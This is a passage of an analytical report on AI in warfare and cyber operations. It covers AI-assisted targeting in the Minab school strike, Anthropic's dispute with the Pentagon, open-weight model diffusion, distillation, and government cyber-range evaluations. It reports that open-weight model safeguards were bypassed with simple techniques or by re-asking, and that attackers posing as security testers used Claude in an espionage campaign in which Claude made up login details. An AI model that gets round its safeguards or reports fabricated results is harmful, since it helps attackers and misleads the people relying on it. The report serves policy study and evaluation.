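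Sources still disagree about whether AI helped the error go uncorrected until the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who had built the target lists over decades. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance and military lawyers can examine. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role. But Klare, describing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, writes that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

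Later reporting gives AI a larger part. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg article that cited officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. The officials listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Their account deserves more weight than those from March because the inquiry had done most of its work by September, though nobody outside the government can check their account against the findings.

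The companies have said little. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A developer may see very little of how its model is working on a classified military network.

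Palantir's statement and the investigators' reported findings could both be true. Software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong record, and people have less chance to notice the error if the software passes on hundreds of records an hour. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it *automation bias*. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing targeting failures even where it did not create the faulty intelligence.

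AI might also have prevented the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings, so a program that compared old and new images or searched the internet could have flagged the school. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the office that was updating the Pentagon's lists of protected sites, and a former branch chief there told the Associated Press that the work had stopped.

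Earlier experience gives little reason to expect that faster targeting alone will protect civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they had reduced civilian harm.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 26 February 2026, two days before the war began, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for continuing to use Claude. The company had loosened its usual rules for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth had ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to agree. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

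On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. According to CSIS, the designation also required all Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. Trump separately told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Anthropic challenged two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support"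 for seeing a national-security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, so the September ruling still stood. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted from the court's record that they would probably agree to rehear the case.

The government's best argument is that elected officials, legislators and courts should decide how a country fights, and that a supplier has no mandate to do so. A term such as "lethal autonomous warfare" needs interpretation, and a commander cannot stop an operation to ask what the company thinks it means. Unlike a missile's maker, a model's developer shapes what its product will refuse to do and may change this in the next version. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence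 its models was a security risk. The Pentagon had made the risk worse by relying on one company. Emil Michael, its technology chief, acknowledged this when he promised never again to be "single-threaded" on one model.

Anthropic can reply that a government unhappy with a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and that the Pentagon had accepted these terms before. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. If the government can exclude a firm from the whole defence supply chain for refusing to allow a particular use of its product, other firms will hesitate to refuse such uses.

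The government has the stronger argument about who should command an army's tools, and Anthropic has the stronger one about whether a company may decline to supply them. Neither argument shows that "any lawful use" is a sufficient limit. Whether it is depends on the law, which legislators mostly wrote before machines could read millions of intercepted messages.

The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can change which model an army uses, but will not change much else unless its competitors insist on the same conditions. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to provide AI on classified networks. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that, by June, a US government brief had stated that the military was using Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, in Project Maven for operations against Iran. According to Akram-Boshar's *Trump Admin Admits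 to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (2026), the government disclosed this while defending Musk's data centre in a lawsuit.

### China's military-civil fusion

China's government tries to prevent such disputes through *military-civil fusion*, a policy of removing barriers between civilian research, private industry and the defence sector. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University examined more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They found that state-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many private firms without obvious military ties had also won contracts. The government seems to be widening its pool of bidders, as the Pentagon has also tried to do, more than forcing firms to do military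 work.

Open-weight models let the Chinese armed forces use civilian AI without contacting its developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a system that answers questions on military subjects. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce the ban once the researchers had the weights. Within days of the report, Meta said it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

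Chinese institutions have since turned to domestic models. In October 2025 Reuters described a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, whose weights are public. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

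These sources show what Chinese forces want more clearly than what they have. Tenders describe what the military wants to buy, manufacturers have an interest in promoting their products, and Reuters could not verify the university's figures. No reporting comparable to that on Maven shows how such systems perform in a war. The evidence does establish that military researchers in a rival state can use a civilian model against its developer's stated wishes.

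### How civilian developers regard misuse

Civilian developers vary widely in how much attention they give to this possibility. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on consultations between 2022 and 2025 with more than 200 people, including company representatives, professors and graduate students. Many small and medium-sized firms said they seldom prioritized dual-use concerns and felt much less equipped to handle them than the large AI companies. The large companies routinely took measures against misuse, but inconsistently, and some were more open than others about their methods. Universities had made only limited efforts to teach the subject.

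People who attend such meetings are probably more interested in misuse than the average developer, so concern among developers overall may be lower. The consultations also give no percentages and cannot show how often a firm's concern led it to change a product.

Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as any use of a technology that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable. By this definition, the same military task can be a misuse of one company's model and an intended use of another's. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the commercial drone market, says it opposes any use of its products as weapons, yet both sides in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale.

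Toyota had a similar problem about ten years earlier, when its pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of ISIS. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI accept the comparison but argue that AI poses a greater risk, because it lowers the skill needed for sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work on a larger scale and may create new ways of doing harm. This makes it riskier to leave precautions to each firm. A firm that pays for them may lose customers to one that does not, so the researchers conclude that governments need to set minimum standards together.

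International negotiators have tended to overlook civilian AI models that armies later adopt. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact leaves out military uses, while talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on AI that armed forces develop.

### Laws that sort AI by purpose

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, faces the same difficulty, because it regulates AI systems largely according to their use. Article 2(3) excludes systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whoever does the work, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army or intelligence service. The Act's preamble explains what happens when a system has more than one purpose:

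| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A firm sells a target-recognition system only to armed forces | No |
| A firm sells a document-analysis system to both banks and an army | Yes, the firm must comply, but the army's military use is exempt |
| An army adopts a system that its maker sold for civilian use | Not to the army's military use |
| A police force borrows a military system for ordinary policing | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |

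Because of the word "exclusively", a company cannot escape the Act by selling to an army as well as to civilians. Developers who put a general-purpose model on the European market have separate duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. These duties still apply if the developer has military customers. The Act therefore covers the civilian uses of a dual-use model fairly well.

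The Act has much less effect on what happens after an army adopts the model. If a European army used a commercial language model to rank targets, the Act would not require anyone to test how it performed in targeting, though the developer might have tested it thoroughly for civilian risks. A developer could also offer a separate military version with the same weights and fewer safeguards, and that version would probably qualify for the exclusion as a system.

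EU legislators drew the line there because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because, according to the preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review whether new weapons are legal. But a program that summarises intelligence may not count as a weapon, and governments rarely publish their reviews. The rules for such programs therefore depend mostly on each country's defence ministry and the contracts it signs.

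## How quickly AI capabilities spread

Conditions of sale and laws that classify AI by its purpose work only while somebody knows who has the model. If AI spreads easily, as premise 3 of Kissinger and colleagues' argument holds, governments will often not know. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support the premise, though capabilities spread with a delay. A few companies control the strongest models, and models that anyone can download roughly match them at computer attacks about four to seven months later.

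Capabilities spread by five routes:

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The whole model | Chips to run it and skill in using it | No |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, but no later versions | Chips and skill | Rarely, because the thief can make copies |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | A good model of its own and compute to train it | No, but the developer can block further copying |
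| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that something is possible | Researchers, data and compute | No |
| Falling cost | More capability for the same money | A model, or the means to train one | No, though chip restrictions may slow it |

### Published and stolen weights

Publishing a model's weights transfers the most capability. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At half a byte per weight, a common compressed format, the file is about 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running the model at a useful speed is harder because the whole file has to fit in the memory of specialised chips. These typically hold 80 to 300 gigabytes each, so the user needs roughly five to eighteen of them. Few people own that many, but a company or an intelligence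 service can easily rent them.

Publishing a model's weights also ends most of the developer's control over misuse. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but a user with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023.

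The safeguards on open-weight models can be easy to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers only had to ask again.

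The developer's last chance to act is therefore before publication. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The company said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Users would have to train the model further to restore those abilities, which probably takes more work than removing refusals. A government might also delay publication by law.

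Theft has much the same result as publication. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Copying a 1.4-terabyte file over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over three hours. Limiting outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed stretches this to about 130 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. If open-weight models catch up within months, a thief's advantage lasts only that long, though those months could matter a great deal to a state at war.

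### Distillation and the American accusation

A firm can also learn from a stronger model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the firm sends the stronger model many thousands of questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This saves money because good training examples are expensive to find. If a weaker model solves a hard programming problem once in 100 attempts, its developer would have to run it about 100 times and check every result to get one good example, whereas a stronger model might supply one at the first attempt. If the stronger model also shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the method as well as the answer.

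On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these models since at least late 2024. The report said that the companies evaded regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

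The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale on which the Chinese companies use it and to the breach of the American firms' terms of use. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, describes this as a direct challenge to the claim that had convinced markets a frontier model could be cheap.

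Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also include gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems make the lists weak evidence about any particular model, but they do not refute the general accusation.

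In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November 2026. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The published figures fit the more modest view better. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of distilled answers cannot have supplied most of its general knowledge. They could have helped a good deal with its reasoning and programming, which developers improve later in training with much less data. The dates also fit this view in the case of Kimi K3, which the agencies claim Moonshot trained using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left time to improve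 an existing model but hardly enough to train one of that size from scratch.

Distillation is also limited because it can transfer only the abilities that appear in a model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary tests but poorly at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attack code, so few such answers would have reached Moonshot's training data. But three months after K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed far better on simulated attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 but received much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot may therefore have developed much of that ability itself. If so, closing suspicious accounts would delay its progress less than Washington hopes.

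### Independent rediscovery

Two companies can reach the same capability without copying each other. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month. AISI ranks the two models' improvements among the largest it has measured, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics considered GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic limited who could use its own model, but it could not give defenders long before another company had a similar one.

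Rival developers read the same research, hire from the same pool of engineers and use similar chips, so it is not surprising when they make similar discoveries at nearly the same time. They also learn from a competitor's successful demonstration which line of work is worth funding. But they still need to train a frontier model themselves, so control of the capability spreads to only a few more companies this way.

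### The measured lag

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, testers give the same tasks to old and new models. They find the closed model whose results an open-weight model matches, then count the months between the two release dates.

In July 2026, AISI published results from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. Some needed only a technically trained person with little security experience, while others needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second used *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. In a range called The Last Ones, a model that already has a foothold in a company's network must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

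Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

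These figures depend on what counts as a match. AISI judged DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable on the short tasks to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI placed it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was three months older than Opus 4.5.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines several cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Part of the lag seems to come from counting up to October rather than to GLM-5.3's release in August. Counting between release dates, as AISI does, gives four to five months.

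UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the best models achieved on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

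Even so, the open-weight model K3 completed the whole of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so in April. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The lag is therefore shorter when measured by first success than by reliable success. A criminal who can try many targets may care more about when a model first succeeds, while a military planner with one target may care more about when it becomes reliable.

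Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and whose weights it published in November, narrowed the gap in reliability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
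|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus software and basic protections | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with one vulnerable website exposed | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Finished none, but once reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A better-secured network with no planted route in | Finished none of 12 attempts | Finished none of 12 attempts |

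The two releases were about four and a half months apart, so AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. But the models that anyone can download after that delay are now more dangerous, because they include the large improvements of spring 2026. Closed models have since improved further. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

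The lag in general ability is similar or a little shorter. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, but Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. The headline figures describe the best open-weight model, and most others are further behind.

### What the tests leave out

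The ranges are easier to break into than most well-run networks. No defenders respond to the attack, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers deliberately included an attack route in every range except Zero Energy, and the new ranges include no cloud services. A model that finishes one can probably break into a small, poorly defended company, but the result is little evidence of whether it could break into a bank whose security staff are watching.

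The samples are also small. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The results are enough to conclude that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 are roughly alike, but not which is better. AISI also did not test how well K3.1 Pro writes exploits, the skill Moonshot said it had reduced. Moonshot may have reduced that skill and still released a model that is good at moving through a network by other means.

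AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. This is the right way to compare abilities, but an ordinary attacker cannot switch off Mythos 5's safeguards, and may find an open-weight model some months behind more useful than a frontier model that refuses to help. The lag also understates how far ahead the leading companies are, because it is measured from a model's release and they often have stronger models in testing.

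### Falling cost

A capability also spreads when it becomes cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and training methods. More actors can afford a given level of capability (the *access effect*), and those who could already afford it can reach a higher level (the *performance effect*).

If a model costs $100 million to train and improvements cut that cost tenfold, a firm with $10 million can then train it. But a firm with $100 million can now train a model that would previously have cost $1 billion. Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest investors will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability, which gives them and their governments some time to prepare before others have it. That time is useful only if they notice the danger and act on it.

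The cost of using models has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. A job that only a government agency would pay for today could come within a small criminal group's budget in a year or two.

AISI found a similar pattern. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These were advertised prices, however, and a developer may price its model low to win customers. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro was cheap but did not get as far as the more expensive models.

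Benchmark prices may also be a poor guide to the cost of a real operation. A benchmark has a fixed question and an automatic way to check the answer, while an attacker may not know which systems a target uses or whether an attempt has worked. Developers can also tune cheap models to do well on well-known tests. Failed attempts add to the cost, though the sums here are still small. A successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If its failed runs cost the same, each success on Doing Life cost about $140, and the only success on Doing Life Advanced cost $420.

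Other expenses may not fall at all. Suppose an operation costs $50,000, of which $10,000 pays for work that a model can do. After two years of price declines at Epoch AI's rate, that work costs $59, but the whole operation still costs just over $40,000. The saving is larger if models take over more of the work.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built an attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of compute. The attack could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who visited the attacker's website. But finding an exploit is only one step, as *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out, and the attacker still has to set up the website and get people to visit it.

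### From having a model to using it

A file can spread much faster than the ability to use it. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it. Britain had an aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck by 1918, and other navies could see how it worked. Few ever operated carriers well, because doing so required expensive ships and aircraft, specially trained crews, and admirals willing to give up plans built around battleships.

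Adopting AI costs less than building a carrier fleet but may require as much reorganisation. An army that downloads a good model has to connect it to its own records, many of which may be out of date or on incompatible systems. It must also train officers to recognise bad answers, and it must decide who may act on good ones. The United States had money, data and a large technology industry, yet it took nine years to go from founding Project Maven to using it on the scale seen in Iran. In his 2018 essay on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz expected commercially developed AI to spread quickly to many armed forces, but he thought their ability to adopt it would affect which of them gained most.

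AI's effect on a whole economy, like electricity's, depends largely on how widely firms adopt it. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide adoption requires a large supply of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors, and that China does much worse on measures of adoption than on measures of innovation. So even if a Chinese model is only three months behind the frontier, China's factories and army may be further behind in using AI.

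Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, leaked onto computers around the world in 2010, and anyone could study it. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argues that its makers had needed detailed intelligence about the plant and extensive preparation, which favoured a powerful state over a weak one. People who copied the file got neither the intelligence nor the preparation. Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb extended the argument to AI in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that when machines make prediction easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, but in war reliable data is scarce and commanders disagree on many decisions.

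This is the best evidence against a simple reading of premise 3, but most of it comes from technologies, such as aircraft carriers, that could not help their owners learn to use them. An AI model can help its users by explaining a target's software, writing the code to connect itself to other tools and carrying out many steps without supervision. Kimi K3.1 Pro worked through the ranges with standard security tools and no human guidance.

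The barriers also affect some users less than others. An army must fit AI into existing command structures, laws and supply systems, and a state planning to sabotage a particular power station still needs to know that station in detail. A criminal group has little to reorganise and can choose whichever victims are badly protected. Open-weight models are therefore likely to help such groups sooner than they help a weak state carry out strategic sabotage.

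## How much harm AI-enabled cyber operations can do

A criminal group that downloads a capable model gains a skill, but this alone does not show how much harm the group can do. Premise 4 of Kissinger and colleagues' argument, that AI can do damage on a strategic scale, sets a high bar, because the damage must change what a state can do or must fear. People often run together four kinds of evidence about it:

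- *Skill*: what a model can do in a test.
- *Attacks*: what someone has used a model to do to real systems.
- *Damage*: what those attacks stole, interrupted or destroyed.
- *Political effect*: what a government did differently as a result.

A model's good test results are only weak evidence that anyone will use it in an attack. Attacks are only weak evidence of damage, because many break nothing, and even expensive damage is only weak evidence that a country will change its policy.

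### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The Stuxnet attack shows what damage software could do without today's AI models. Stuxnet, which journalists have traced to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Iran replaced them within months. Obama administration officials estimated that the attack delayed the nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, according to The New York Times. Ivanka Barzashka, however, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that it was neither very effective nor well timed.

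NotPetya did far more economic damage. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released it through an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread partly by using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and unknown hackers had leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many computer owners had not installed it. The malware soon spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies and also hit firms in Russia.

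The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed it to Andy Greenberg for *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). The White House did not publish its calculation. Greenberg lists losses at six large companies, from $870 million at the drug maker Merck to $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, totaling about $2.3 billion. The rest is an estimate for everyone else, so the total is best read as an order of magnitude. For comparison, Hurricane Harvey did about $125 billion of damage in the United States two months later.

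Ukraine suffered the most relative to its size. A senior official told Greenberg that NotPetya had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. Ukraine still made no concessions to Russia. The main political result was that Western governments publicly blamed Russia and the United States imposed sanctions. NotPetya is therefore a borderline case of strategic damage, and a useful benchmark for the harm that AI-enabled cyber operations could do.

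### Skill in tests

Results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, were an early sign of how much models had improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

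Small gains in a model's reliability at each step greatly raise its chance of finishing a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 96.3 per cent of the time will finish about 30 per cent of its attempts, while one with a 98.4 per cent success rate per step will finish about 60 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry many of them, but the same effect helps explain why models can go within a few months from never finishing an attack to finishing it often.

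AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is closer to Stuxnet's attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck on the ordinary computers and never reached the industrial ones. The newer version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The paper finds that each time testers multiplied a model's computing by the same factor, its progress rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker with more money can get further with the same model.

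AISI also measures a model's skill by how long an expert would need to do the tasks the model can complete. From its tests, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview then solved the six longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to estimate how much longer a task it could complete.

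Mythos Preview improved most at exploiting security flaws, the step that causes harm. On Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that and companies had begun to spend far more on the search.

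All of these results came from undefended networks or isolated exercises. AISI's Zero Energy range was meant to be more realistic, and included endpoint protection (software that watches each computer for attacks). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the five in that headline, and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

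Like the other ranges, Zero Energy had no active defenders, and it was also easier than a well-run real network in other ways. The testers turned off one built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security patches. A configuration error also let the models reach protected machines more directly than the designers intended. But the range was not trivial, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same conditions.

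Tests on real products show AI's limits more clearly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cyber-testing firm Irregular, covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but on none in the top category, "Elite". The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

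### Attacks on real systems

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people making a few important decisions. The attackers, who had told Claude that they were security testers, broke into a small number of their targets.

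If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper limit, because the work left to people may be the slowest part. Claude also made up some results, including login details that did not work, and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its output. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic published few technical details.

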